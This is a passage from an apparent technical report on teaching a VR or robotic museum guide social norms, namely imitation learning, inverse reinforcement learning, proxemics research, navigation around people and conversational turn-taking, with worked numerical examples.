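Suppose half of the pairs in the recordings prefer newcomers to stop 0.6 metres away and the other half prefer 1.4 metres, that newcomers do as each pair prefers, and that nothing in the guide's observation distinguishes the two groups. If the guide always stops at distance *x*, its average squared error is

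½(x − 0.6)² + ½(x − 1.4)²

This is smallest at *x* = 1.0, so the guide would stop at 1 metre. No newcomer chose that distance, and it is too close for half of the pairs and too far for the other half.

A multi-modal policy avoids this by predicting a probability distribution that can have several peaks. One version adds together two bell curves:

p(x | o) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²)

Each curve has a weight *w*, a centre *μ* and a spread *σ*. Minimising the cloning objective would put the centres at 0.6 and 1.4 metres, with equal weights. If the spread is 0.1 metres, the guide is about 1,500 times less likely to stop near 1 metre than near either peak. DeepMind's agents represented several peaks differently. To move the mouse, a policy chose one of nine squares, then one of nine smaller squares inside it, and so on, so it could favour the left and the right without favouring the middle.

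However, a policy with two peaks still has to pick one. Picking at random will give the wrong distance for half of the pairs. The policy must also stick to its choice, because a guide that chose again 15 times a second would shuffle back and forth.

The better solution is to find out what distinguishes the groups. If the pairs who preferred 0.6 metres were all in a noisy room, adding the noise level to the observation would let even an agent trained with squared error learn both distances. If there is no such clue, the museum could have the guide stop at the 1.4-metre peak and come closer when the visitors invite it.

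#### Small errors that add up

A cloned guide also has trouble recovering from its own mistakes. Few people in the recordings will have blundered between two visitors, so the guide has few examples of how to back out. Once it drifts slightly off a normal path, it is in a situation with fewer examples in the recordings, so its next mistake is more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010):

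J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

*J* is the expected total cost of an episode with *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. *π** is the demonstrators' policy and *π* is the clone's. *ε* is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrators, averaged over the situations they encountered. *T* is squared because one mistake can raise the cost of every later step, and a longer episode has both more chances for a mistake and more steps for it to affect.

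Suppose an approach takes 20 seconds, or 300 steps, and the guide makes a mistake on one step in a thousand. If it always recovered immediately, it would spend an average of 0.3 steps off course. If it never recovered, it would have a 26% chance of going wrong at some point and would spend an average of 41 steps off course, or nearly three seconds, which is within the bound of 90 steps. Doubling the length of the approach would raise this average to 149 steps.

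A real guide would fall somewhere between these cases. Visitors might step aside and let it recover, but it couldn't recover if they walked away.

One remedy is to collect examples of recovery from mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described DAgger, a method that runs the policy, has an expert say what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Under suitable conditions, the total error grows in proportion to *T* instead of its square. A member of the museum's staff could do something similar by taking control of the avatar whenever it goes wrong in a practice session.

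The museum also has to test the guide in closed loop, where its actions change what happens next, to see whether it can recover from mistakes. In a replayed recording, the visitors would keep chatting even if the guide walked through them. Tests on recordings can also be misleading. In DeepMind's experiments, agents that had practised in the playroom were worse at predicting what people did in unseen recordings than agents trained only by cloning, but they were better at carrying out instructions and answering questions.

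### Practising until the behaviour looks human

The practice in the playroom used a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two models against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D(s)* that a situation *s* came from a human recording rather than from the policy. In DeepMind's version, the discriminator minimises

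−E_human[ ln D(s) ] − E_policy[ ln(1 − D(s)) ]

and the policy tries to collect as much as possible of the reward

r(s) = −ln(1 − D(s))

If the discriminator gives even odds that a situation came from a person, *D* is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69. If the guide is standing between two people who are talking, which human newcomers rarely do, *D* might be 0.01 and the reward also about 0.01. The guide would therefore learn to move out of the way, even if no recording shows a person doing so.

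DeepMind compared combinations of three training methods on a simple task, putting a named object on a bed, using 40,498 successful human episodes. The methods were cloning, adversarial training, and extra training to help the models interpret what they saw, which included exercises such as matching an instruction to the right scene. Cloning alone produced an agent that seemed to pick up objects at random. Adversarial training didn't work on its own or with the extra training. Cloning and adversarial training together gave reasonable results, but cloning with the extra training did at least as well. Combining all three worked best.

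Much of the improvement therefore came from better perception rather than better imitation. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that AI models have often learned a norm but fail to detect that it applies. Training the guide to recognise which visitors are talking to each other might help more than improving how it copies newcomers.

The playroom tasks were about objects, so the results don't show whether the agents would have kept a polite distance. Adversarial training also rewards behaviour for being typical, whether or not it is polite. If one newcomer in ten interrupts, a guide that never interrupted would be easier to tell from a person and could lose reward. The discriminator may also rely on irrelevant details. DeepMind's researchers worried that it would memorise the exact colour of a few pixels, and in a gallery it might learn to recognise the jitter of a VR headset.

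The guide needs someone to practise with, so the museum could train simulated visitors from the recordings. DeepMind similarly trained its agents to give instructions as well as follow them, so that two of them could play together. But the guide and the simulated visitors may settle on customs of their own, such as always falling silent when the guide raises an arm. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self Play* (2019) found that agents that learn together are likely to adopt conventions that don't work with the group they later join, and that adding a few samples of that group's behaviour to the training helped. The museum should therefore keep human recordings in the training throughout, as DeepMind did.

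Real people could take over once the guide is competent enough not to waste their time. DeepMind's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), recommends starting with imitation because people are more willing to keep interacting with an agent that shows some basic intelligence. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) describes live interaction as the closest measure of how well an agent cooperates with people, but slow, expensive and hard to control.

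### Inferring the reason for the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the goals or constraints that would explain what people did. A common version gives each situation a reward

R(s) = w · φ(s)

where *φ(s)* lists features, such as the distance to each visitor and whether anyone is talking, and *w* is how much each feature counts. It then assumes that people tend to choose actions that lead to more reward:

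P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

*Q(s, a)* is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards usually counting for less. *β* represents how reliably people choose the best action. Training adjusts the weights *w* to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Inferring the reasons behind people's behaviour can help an agent in situations the recordings don't cover. A guide that had inferred a penalty for blocking people's view could avoid doing so in a room with a completely different layout, whereas a cloned guide might have no similar example to copy.

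But several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Newcomers who stop 1.2 metres from people at a painting may be respecting personal space or getting the best view. Recordings made in front of other paintings could help tell these explanations apart. Distinguishing a norm from a private preference is harder, because the method would assign the same penalty to standing close in both cases.

#### A separate reward for each norm

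Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, extend this approach to norms that apply only some of the time. Their agent learns one reward for its task, another for each norm, and a function that decides how much each of them counts at the moment:

R(s, c) = Σₖ αₖ(s, c) Rₖ(s)

The context *c* includes things outside the task, such as whether a guest wants a drink. The weights *αₖ* add up to 1.

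For example, speaking now might be worth +1 for the guide's task and −1 under a norm against interrupting. While the visitors are talking, the weights might be 0.2 for the task and 0.8 for the norm, which gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the guide waits. During a lull, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give +0.8, so it speaks.

Separate rewards also save computation. If each of five guests either wants something or doesn't, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Treating every combination as a different state makes part of the calculation take 32² = 1,024 times as long. With one reward for the task and one for each guest, that part takes only about six times as long.

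Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, a waiter crossed a party to reach the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and avoiding the others. In the other, a supply car had to stop for a marathon runner who needed a break, but keep away from one who was just passing. The waiter learned to match the expert's behaviour. With five supply points, the car learned to help the runner most of the time and seldom got in the way. A standard method trained on the same 500 demonstrations did worse at helping.

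A computer generated all the demonstrations by following the researchers' own rules, so real people may be much harder to learn from. The method also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the context. That is reasonable for a guest's thirst, but not for whether guests are talking, because the guide can end a conversation just by arriving.

#### Adding norms to a known task

The museum already knows the guide's task, so it only needs to infer the norms. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offers a way to combine the two. The policy maximises

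E[ Σₜ λ(f(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)) + (1 − λ) r₀(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here *r₀* is the known reward for the task, and *f* is a reward learned from human demonstrations through adversarial training. The −log *π* term discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. The designer sets *λ*, between 0 and 1, to control how much the demonstrations count.

Peschl tried this in a simple simulation of a burning warehouse. The agent's task was to spend time on a particular square, which could represent something like calling the fire brigade. In ten demonstrations, people mostly ignored the square and rescued lost workers. With *λ* at 0.1, the agent learned to spend time on the square and rescue workers.

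Demonstrators could therefore show the guide only how to behave around visitors, while the museum writes a separate reward for delivering the right information. But rescuing people from a fire is a much clearer goal than not being a nuisance, and Peschl acknowledges that a programmer could easily have written a reward for the rescue. The method also assumes that the demonstrations agree with each other. If some newcomers wait for a pause and others wait to be noticed, the inferred reward may be inaccurate.

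### Learning from disapproval

The methods so far infer norms from what people do. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead infer them from reactions to behaviour in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In their simulated worlds, any agent can zap a nearby agent. Every agent receives a record of who had the chance to zap whom, what the situation looked like and whether the zap happened.

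Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of a behaviour. It also has a built-in motivation to punish what the group punishes. In two simulated problems that required cooperation, groups of these agents formed norms that reduced free-riding and left each agent better off on average. These norms developed from patterns that first appeared by chance, so a group could settle on one way of cooperating when another would have been better.

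This comes closer to learning a norm than copying does, because the classifier learns what people object to. The museum guide would need only the classifier, since it should not punish visitors.

Vinitsky and colleagues treat every missed chance to punish as approval, which is a problem when people are too polite to object. Suppose that 200 of the museum's 1,000 approaches are unwelcome, but visitors visibly object to only 50. The classifier would then receive 950 examples of approval, 150 of them wrong, and would estimate that 5% of approaches are unwelcome instead of 20%. The guide would therefore learn to be ruder than if all the visitors who minded had objected.

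The interviews after each staged session would reveal some of these hidden objections. An expert could also label the recordings, as in the study by Dobre and colleagues. They left engagement undefined and relied on the expert's judgement because they wanted their game's designer to decide how characters should respond. The museum wants to know what visitors think, so it should use several labellers and check their labels against the interviews.

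Dobre and colleagues showed their expert only the participants' heads and hands, which was all the data the model had. The museum should do the same with its labellers. If they can see a frown that isn't in the guide's data, some of their labels will appear random relative to that data.

A model that works in a study may still not suit a finished product. Dobre, Gillies and colleagues report in *More than buttons on controllers* that one of their partners, the studio Maze Theory, ran into performance problems and left the engagement model out of its *Peaky Blinders* VR game. The other partner used the same method in a prototype karaoke game, where a virtual singer responded to how involved the player seemed.

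### Language models with bodies

Recent systems generate a character's words and movements together. *SOLAMI* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes in a VR user's speech and body movement and produces both in reply. It converts movement into tokens, the units that a language model works with, so it can process a wave much as it processes a word. The character can wave back, dance with the user or answer a question.

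Few recordings contain speech and full-body movement from both sides of a conversation, so Jiang and colleagues made synthetic ones by combining scripts from a language model with existing motion capture. In their tests, SOLAMI responded more naturally and faster than the systems they compared it with.

For the guide, this could replace a lot of separate software for talking and gesturing. But synthetic conversations contain the language model's predictions of what people would do, so they don't show real reactions such as annoyance. SOLAMI is also designed for conversations between one user and one character, whereas the guide has to deal with two people who are already talking to each other. The museum's recordings would be most useful for teaching such a model how to join in.

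### A training plan for the guide

After training a general model on Embody 3D, the museum could use behavioural cloning to teach it the recorded approaches. A thousand approaches is far fewer than DeepMind's 610,608 episodes, but DeepMind's agents had to learn to see as well as act. The guide would receive distances, angles and speech as separate inputs, so it would have much less to learn. Its policy should be able to represent a distribution over actions with several peaks.

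The engineers should first remove abusive recordings, then train the guide to imitate only the approaches that participants were comfortable with. The approaches that made participants uncomfortable are still useful for training a classifier to predict when an approach will bother someone. In practice sessions with simulated visitors, the guide could earn a reward for delivering its information and lose some of it whenever the classifier predicts annoyance. It could also keep training on the human recordings so that it doesn't develop habits that people don't have. Explicit rules should override the trained behaviour where the museum already knows what the guide should do, such as during a fire alarm.

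Next, staff would play the visitors and take control when the guide goes wrong. The museum could then compare this guide with one trained only by cloning, by having each approach people neither has encountered before. If visitors can't tell the difference, the museum should keep the guide trained only by cloning, because it is simpler and would be easier to retrain when a participant withdraws.

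## Personal space

As the guide crosses the gallery towards the two visitors, it has to choose a route that doesn't crowd anyone and a place to stop. A policy trained on recordings will copy both from the people recorded. Distances are easy to calculate from a log, but it is harder to tell which ones reflect where people wanted to stand.

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall founded proxemics, the study of how people use distance and orientation towards each other. He divided the space around a person into four zones. *Proxemics and Social Interactions in an Instrumented Virtual Reality Workshop* (Williamson, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the limits below. The museum examples are illustrations.

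| Zone | Distance | Example in a museum |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Under 0.45 m | A couple leaning over a small drawing |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Two friends talking |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | A visitor asking a member of staff for directions |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | A lecturer speaking to a tour group |

Hall based his zones mainly on middle-class American adults, and the distances people keep vary with age, culture, mood, setting and how well they know each other. The zones are therefore only a rough first guess at where the guide should stand. Under Hall's scheme, a stranger with something to say should stop in the social zone, but that zone is 2.4 metres deep. The guide might seem pushy at the near edge and would have to raise its voice at the far edge.

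### Measuring distance from a log

Suppose person *i* stands at *p_i*, facing in direction *f_i* (an arrow of length 1), and person *j* stands at *p_j*. The distance between them, and the angle by which *i* is turned away from *j*, are

d = |p_j − p_i|

α_ij = arccos( f_i · (p_j − p_i) / d )

An angle of 0° means that *i* is facing *j* directly, and 180° means that *i* has turned their back. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007) adds the two avatars' angles to get a "gaze sum". If one avatar is 8° off and the other is 40° off, the sum is 48°.

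A low gaze sum is a good sign that two people are talking, but it misses the pairs the guide will meet most often, visitors standing shoulder to shoulder at a painting. Each is turned 90° away from the other, so their gaze sum is 180°, which is also the average for two avatars facing in random directions. The museum would also need data on who is speaking and when, because two people who stay close and take turns speaking are probably together. Williamson and colleagues had no such data from their workshop because they had promised participants not to log audio. They added a measure of microphone volume to their software only afterwards.

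Engineers also have to separate conversations from people walking past. Someone who passes half a metre from another person at 1.2 metres per second is within 1.2 metres of them for less than two seconds. Counting only pairs who have stayed nearly still for five seconds would exclude these encounters, but it requires frequent measurements, which some logs lack. The workshop software saved a position every 1,000 rendered frames, or roughly every 23 seconds at the average frame rate. The researchers then resampled the data to one position every six seconds, so many positions in the final dataset are estimates. The dataset can show where people gathered, but not how someone approached a group.

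The next choice is when to measure the distance. Some studies use the shortest distance between two people, which a single stumble can determine. In *The Impact of Navigation on Proxemics in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, Connolly, Buck and colleagues (2025) instead measured the distance between heads every half second and averaged it over the whole conversation. The average is better for deciding where the guide should stop, but the minimum is still useful for checking that it never comes dangerously close.

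Differences in height can distort measured distances between people. If a guide's head is 1.7 metres from the floor and a wheelchair user's is 1.2 metres, a head-to-head distance of 1.6 metres is only 1.52 metres along the floor. The problem is worse on platforms where avatars can fly, because someone hovering 2 metres directly above another person is 2 metres away in three dimensions but zero metres away horizontally. The log should therefore record horizontal and vertical distance separately.

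The distance *d* also needs correcting for avatar size. One option is to subtract how far each body extends towards the other, which gives the gap between them. If a dragon's centre is 2 metres from a person's, and the dragon extends 1 metre forward and the person 15 cm, the gap is 85 cm, whereas two people at the same distance would have a gap of 1.7 metres. Another option is to divide the distance by the avatars' scale, so that two double-sized avatars 3 metres apart count as 1.5 metres apart.

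The two corrections can give different results, and it isn't clear which better matches how crowded people feel. *Size Matters* (Ashrafi, Vona et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that larger avatars may make people stand further away, but its own study of avatars projected on a wall did not measure distance. The staged study can avoid the question by giving everyone a human-sized avatar.

### Evidence that people keep their distance in virtual worlds

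The clearest evidence comes from experiments with headsets. In *Interpersonal distance in immersive virtual environments*, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) measured how close participants came to a virtual human while walking across a virtual room. Participants kept further from its front than from its back, which obstacle avoidance alone would not explain. They also gave more space to computer-controlled figures that looked back at them.

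In a second experiment, the virtual human walked up to the participants. Bailenson and colleagues told some of them that a person controlled it and others that a computer did. When it invaded their space, people moved further away if they believed a computer controlled it. A computer will also control the guide, and visitors will probably know this. The distances that people keep from each other's avatars may therefore be too short for the guide.

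Yee and colleagues looked for similar behaviour among ordinary users of Second Life, who steer with a keyboard and mouse. Six research assistants explored it for seven weeks and ran a script wherever they found people interacting. The script recorded the position and direction of each of the 16 nearest avatars, and whether it was typing. The assistants skipped places such as dance clubs and classrooms, where the activity determines where people stand. Their 417 snapshots contained 8,418 pairs of avatars, but most were far apart, so the researchers analysed only the 835 pairs within 3.66 metres, Hall's limit for social distance.

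Pairs of male avatars stood 2.36 metres apart on average, female pairs 2.34 metres and mixed pairs 2.09 metres. The abstract reports that male pairs stood further apart than female pairs, but the gap was only 2 cm. The significant difference was between the mixed pairs and the other two groups. The paper cites a review of 110 studies, of which only 27 found the expected pattern, with male pairs furthest apart and female pairs closest. These results are a poor basis for making the guide stand at different distances from men and women.

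Avatars that stood closer together tended to look away from each other more, as people do in a crowded lift, but the correlation was only −0.10, so distance accounted for about 1% of the variation in gaze.

The averages are weak evidence of how far apart people like to stand, because the cutoff could have produced them. If avatars stood at random, pairs within 3.66 metres of each other would be 2.44 metres apart on average, two-thirds of the cutoff. This is close to the averages for male-male and female-female pairs, though the average for mixed pairs is harder to explain this way. If an engineer trained the guide to stop at the average distance in a log like this, its stopping distance would mostly reflect the cutoff.

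Williamson and colleagues tracked a more coherent group, at an academic workshop held in Mozilla Hubs in April 2020. Only three of the 26 users wore headsets. The software let avatars pass through each other, yet people rarely came within half a metre of one another. When they did, it was often because they had entered the room at the same point, and they quickly moved apart. One participant described "always trying not to invade anyone's personal space", which suggests that people were following a norm as well as a habit when they kept their distance.

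During small-group discussions in a 20 by 30 metre room, people's nearest neighbours were mostly within the personal and social zones. During the keynote talk, in a 70 by 40 metre outdoor space, people spread out into the public zone. Williamson and colleagues conclude that both the activity and the space affected distance, but the two changed together, so the data cannot separate their effects. Connolly and colleagues cite other studies in which people stood further apart in smaller rooms, both real and virtual. The workshop participants may therefore have stood closer together in the small room because they were having a discussion, even though the room's size would be expected to have the opposite effect.

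These studies measure where people stand, but a norm also requires that people mind when someone stands elsewhere. Nierula, Lafci and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions*, tested this with an avatar that approached the participant, as the guide will. Each of the 16 people in the analysis first said "stop" when the avatar reached the limit of their comfort, on average 1.47 metres away. In later trials, the avatar either stopped outside this limit or came to about a third of that distance from them, roughly half a metre for a typical participant.

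People reported more discomfort when the avatar came too close. Their skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of arousal, but mainly while the avatar stood near them rather than while it approached. An angry face made people more uncomfortable at either distance. If the guide comes too close, it should back away promptly, because staying there seems to be worse than the approach itself. This conclusion is tentative because only 12 participants had usable skin measurements.

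### What distorts the recorded distances

The controls that people use to move can change how close they stop to a character. Connolly and colleagues asked 70 people, most of them students, to approach an AI character that could hold a spoken conversation. It played a gallery assistant, and participants had to find out a fact about a painting from it. They talked to it from an average of 1.52 metres away when they walked and 1.31 metres when they teleported, by pointing a controller at a spot on the floor and moving there instantly.

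Participants who teleported didn't seem to prefer being closer. Several complained of overshooting or ending up too close. They could teleport as often as they liked, but typically jumped once and tried again only if they had landed very badly. Connolly and colleagues suggest that they misjudged the distance and then found it too much trouble to correct. A log of teleporting users would therefore contain thousands of distances that neither person wanted, and a guide that copied them would stand about 20 cm too close. The museum should have participants walk in the staged study, and any other log should record how each user moves.

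A headset's field of view can also affect how close people stand. The headset that Nierula and colleagues used shows 106°, or 53° to each side, so two people standing side by side at a painting can't see each other unless they turn their heads. Someone may not know that their avatar is 30 cm from another person's shoulder. Workshop participants in Williamson and colleagues' study had trouble sensing what was behind their avatars, and some found distances hard to judge even in front of them. Engineers would learn more from the recordings if they gave less weight to distances between people who couldn't see each other.

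The distance people find comfortable can also change during a session. Participants in Nierula and colleagues' study let the avatar come closer as the experiment went on, and rated the same intrusions as less uncomfortable. Recordings from the end of a long session, or of people who spend every evening in crowded virtual rooms, may therefore show shorter distances than a first-time visitor would like.

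### When software keeps people apart

If a platform enforces a minimum distance between users, as Meta does with its personal boundary of about 1.2 metres, its logs have no examples of people standing closer. A model trained on those logs may therefore learn the software's limit as if it were a human preference.

For example, suppose that newcomers' preferred stopping distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 30 cm. About 75% of them would want to stop closer than 1.2 metres. If the boundary stops all of these people at 1.2 metres, the average distance in the log will be about 1.25 metres instead of 1 metre. The recorded distances will also look very consistent, which an engineer might take as evidence of a strong norm.

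A large cluster of distances within a few centimetres of each other should arouse suspicion, because people's preferences vary more than that. An engineer might take it as evidence for Hall's zones, since it falls almost exactly where Hall put the limit between personal and social distance.

Statisticians call such data censored. A distance of 1.2 metres in this log means only that the newcomer wanted to stand 1.2 metres away or closer. If *b* is the boundary, *k* people stopped at it and the others stopped at distances *dᵢ*, engineers can look for the distribution of preferences that maximises

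L = F(b)ᵏ ∏ f(dᵢ)

Here *f* is how common each preferred distance is, and *F(b)* is the share of people who prefer to stand at *b* or closer. This can recover the average preference of 1 metre only if the engineers assumed the right shape for the curve. In the example, the boundary hides three-quarters of the curve.

If the engineers instead used only pairs who had both switched the boundary off, the guide might learn to stand too close to strangers, because these people are probably friends or unusually relaxed about closeness. The boundary also removes most of the reactions that would show where discomfort begins, because people don't step back from an avatar that can't get near them. During the staged study, the museum should leave boundaries off in its own gallery and give every participant a button that pushes others away.

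### Learning to walk around people

Before it can stop, the guide has to cross a room where other visitors are walking. *LocoVR* (Takeyama, Liu and Sra, 2024) provides recordings of this kind of movement. Pairs of people wearing headsets walked around the same virtual home while sharing a real room of 10 by 10 metres. For about five minutes, each person walked to a series of markers that the other couldn't see. Each time they reached one, the next appeared at least 2 metres away. The two often got in each other's way and had to wait, step aside or take a longer route.

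Takeyama and colleagues recorded 7,071 walks by 32 participants, in 25 different pairs, through 131 virtual homes made from 3D scans of real buildings. Trackers followed each person's head, hands, waist and ankles. In more than 70% of the walks, the two people came within 2 metres of each other. Their avatars matched their real positions, so participants who bumped into an avatar also bumped into the person. This makes the distances more trustworthy than those from social VR, where avatars can collide without the people touching. But nearly all the participants were under 30, and the researchers acknowledge that the data lacks children, older people and people with limited mobility.

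They used the recordings to train neural networks for three tasks:

- predicting someone's whole path to a known goal, from a map and one second of both people's movement
- predicting where both people would be over the next three seconds
- guessing someone's goal from up to six seconds of their movement.

The researchers then tested the networks on 450 walks that five people made in a real furnished room. They compared LocoVR with two existing collections from the physical world. GIMO has 187 walks by people walking alone in 19 scenes. THOR-MAGNI has about 10,000 walks by several people at once, but in only four similar layouts. The table shows how the same type of network performed after training on each collection.

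| Training data | Average path error, goal over 6 m away | Average position error, 2 to 3 seconds ahead | Goal object among top three guesses, goal within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoVR | 0.19 m | 0.44 m | 72.2% |
| GIMO | 0.36 m | 0.55 m | 49.2% |
| THOR-MAGNI | 0.30 m | 1.14 m | 40.1% |

Recordings from VR therefore helped more with predicting real walking than these two collections of real walking. But when the goal was over 6 metres away, the network trained on LocoVR had the right object among its top three guesses only 13.5% of the time, no better than chance. For predicting paths, a simple method that avoids obstacles and needs no training had an error of 0.26 metres, lower than that of the networks trained on either of the older collections.

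The gains came mostly from the number and variety of walks. When Takeyama and colleagues cut LocoVR to the size of GIMO, the path error rose from 0.19 to 0.33 metres. When they instead removed all information about the other person's movement, the error rose by just over a centimetre. The network's predictions thus improved much more from learning how people get around furniture than from learning how they get around each other.

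Average errors may hide the moments that matter most for politeness, because on many walks the other person wasn't in the way. In examples the researchers selected, the network predicted a detour around the other person when it was given that person's movements. Without them, it predicted a path across the person's route. A better test for the guide would measure errors only on walks where two people's shortest routes crossed.

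The guide could learn from LocoVR how to walk through a busy gallery, but not where to stop and talk, because the participants had no reason to approach each other.

### Starting from a model of comfort

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, take a different approach. They start with a formula for how uncomfortable an agent makes people at each point in a room, then train the agent to find paths that cause little discomfort. The formula and its numbers come from earlier psychology experiments on how people walk around others. For one agent and one person at distance *d*, the discomfort is

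F = (I_agent × I_person) / d²

Each *I* represents how strongly that body affects the space around it:

I = m · max(0, cos θ) + n + c · w

The angle *θ* is measured between the direction someone faces and the direction of the other, so the first term is largest when they face the other directly and falls to zero when they turn away. The second term, *n*, is the same in every direction. In the third term, *w* is the width of the body as seen by the other, which ranges from 0.175 metres from the side to 0.285 metres from the front or back, and *c* is 1.43. The values of *m* and *n* are 0.321 and 0.856 for the agent, and 0.438 and 0.630 for the person.

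Kou and colleagues divide *F* by 10.18 and cap the result at 1. If the guide and a visitor face each other, the discomfort is 0.04 at 2.4 metres and 0.16 at 1.2 metres. It reaches 1 at about 48 cm, close to Hall's limit for intimate distance. If the visitor's back is turned at 1.2 metres, the discomfort drops to 0.11, which agrees with Bailenson and colleagues' finding that people keep further from others' fronts. But following this formula would be a mistake in the last part of the guide's approach, because visitors may be startled by a voice from behind them.

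The agent then learns by trial and error, with a reward for each 45 cm step that amounts to

r = (D_before − D_after) / 0.45 − 1 − σ ΣF′

*D* is the agent's distance to its destination, the −1 is a penalty for the energy used in a step, and *ΣF′* is the total discomfort the agent causes to everyone nearby. The designer chooses *σ*, the weight given to that discomfort. With *σ* at 0, the agent took the shortest path. At 2, it made such wide detours that the researchers called its behaviour too conservative, and they settled on 0.5.

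In a test of the result, 30 people wearing headsets stood still as an agent walked past, either alone or in a group of three. They rated paths from this method and from two older rule-based methods on a scale of 1 to 5. The new method averaged 4.21, which was 1.12 points higher than the better of the other two. In a separate simulation of 42 scenes with a person standing in the way, the agent crossed in front of the person's face in five scenes, compared with 23 without the term for the direction people face.

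This is good evidence that people liked the paths, but the task was fairly easy. The people in the scenes never moved, the agent followed a path computed beforehand, and Kou and colleagues trained it separately for each type of scene. They also didn't compare it with an agent trained on human recordings, so it is unclear which approach people would prefer.

Networks trained on LocoVR can learn things that nobody thought to put in a formula, such as when to wait at a doorway, but they need thousands of walks and it is hard to tell why they chose a path. The formula has only a few numbers, so engineers can see why the agent kept its distance and change that distance with a single setting. The agent trained with it needed only 10,000 training steps. However, that agent can't learn about anything the formula omits. Under the formula, the most comfortable guide is always the one furthest away,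 so a guide that has to talk to people needs some other reason to approach them.

For the museum, it makes sense to start with the formula and fit its numbers to data from the staged study. A thousand approaches should be plenty for estimating half a dozen numbers, but they would be a small dataset for training a network from scratch. If the fitted formula consistently mispredicts where people walk or when they feel crowded, the engineers could then train a network to correct it.

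### Where the guide should stop

Suppose twelve newcomers in the staged study approached pairs of visitors, and their average distances from the nearer visitor while talking were, in metres:

0.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 3.1

The recordings show that the person at 0.3 metres was an actor crowding the visitors on purpose, and the one at 3.1 metres was calling to somebody else, so neither distance belongs in the calculation. In interviews afterwards, the visitors said the other ten approaches were comfortable.

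The average of these ten distances is 1.38 metres, but a distance near the top of the comfortable range is safer for the guide. The newcomers did the approaching, and people generally want more room when someone approaches them. Visitors may also want more room from a computer than from a person. Nine of the ten newcomers stopped at 1.6 metres or closer, so 1.6 metres is a reasonable choice.

The robot also needs a margin for sensing error and stopping distance. If it can locate visitors to within 5 cm and takes up to 10 cm to stop, it should aim to stay 1.6 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.75 metres away. The avatar doesn't need this margin, because the software has everyone's exact position and can stop it instantly. If the robot's base sticks out further in front of its head than a person's body does, the engineers should add the difference to the robot's distance.

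The guide has to keep this distance from both visitors. If they stand 1 metre apart and the guide approaches the midpoint between them at a right angle to the line joining them, it should stop √(1.75² − 0.5²) ≈ 1.68 metres from that point. This is slightly further than the distances of about 1.5 metres in the experiments by Connolly and colleagues and by Nierula and colleagues, which leaves the visitors room to come closer if they want to.

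With only ten approaches, one unusual newcomer could change the result considerably. The full study would have about a thousand, enough to calculate separate distances for a few common situations. The guide would still need rules for adjusting to what is happening in front of it, such as these:

| Situation | What the guide should do |
|---|---|
| The room is noisy | Stop at about 1.4 metres, near the middle of the comfortable range, so that visitors can hear it |
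| A visitor steps towards it | Stay still and let the visitor choose the distance |
| A visitor steps back | Stay still or back away, and never follow |
| Both visitors have their backs turned | Circle round into view while still several metres away |
| A narrow passage leaves less than 1.75 metres | Wait until the visitors come out |
| The fire alarm sounds | Speak at once from wherever it is |

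The guide should start again from 1.75 metres with each new pair. If it kept learning from visitors who no longer minded it coming close after half an hour of talking, it would gradually start standing closer to people who had just arrived.

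## Turn-taking and gesture

The guide has stopped 1.75 metres from the two visitors, who are still talking. It has to find a moment to speak, and may have to get their attention silently first. People do this with signals that last a fraction of a second, so a short delay or a gap in the recordings can make an otherwise well-trained guide behave rudely.

### How people time their turns

When one person stops talking, the next typically starts about 200 milliseconds later. But as Levinson and Torreira (2015) point out in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, people need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare even a single word. They must therefore plan their reply while the other person is still talking, and predict where the sentence will end.

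Levinson and Torreira defend three rules that Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson proposed in the 1970s. The rules apply at every point where a turn could be complete:

1. If the speaker has selected someone, for example with a name or a look, that person should talk next.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on.

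These rules are for people already in the conversation. If the visitors haven't let the guide join, it isn't entitled to the next turn when they pause.

Overlaps are common but short. In some collections of recordings they occur in about 40% of speaker changes, but Levinson and Torreira calculate that they take up less than 5% of the speech. People don't notice an overlap or gap of less than about 120 milliseconds. They do mind real interruptions, so speaking one at a time is a social norm as well as a regularity.

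People also read meaning into long gaps. In experiments, those who heard a gap of 600 milliseconds or more before a reply began to suspect that the answer was unwelcome. One caller asked whether somebody would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered "Probably not" himself.

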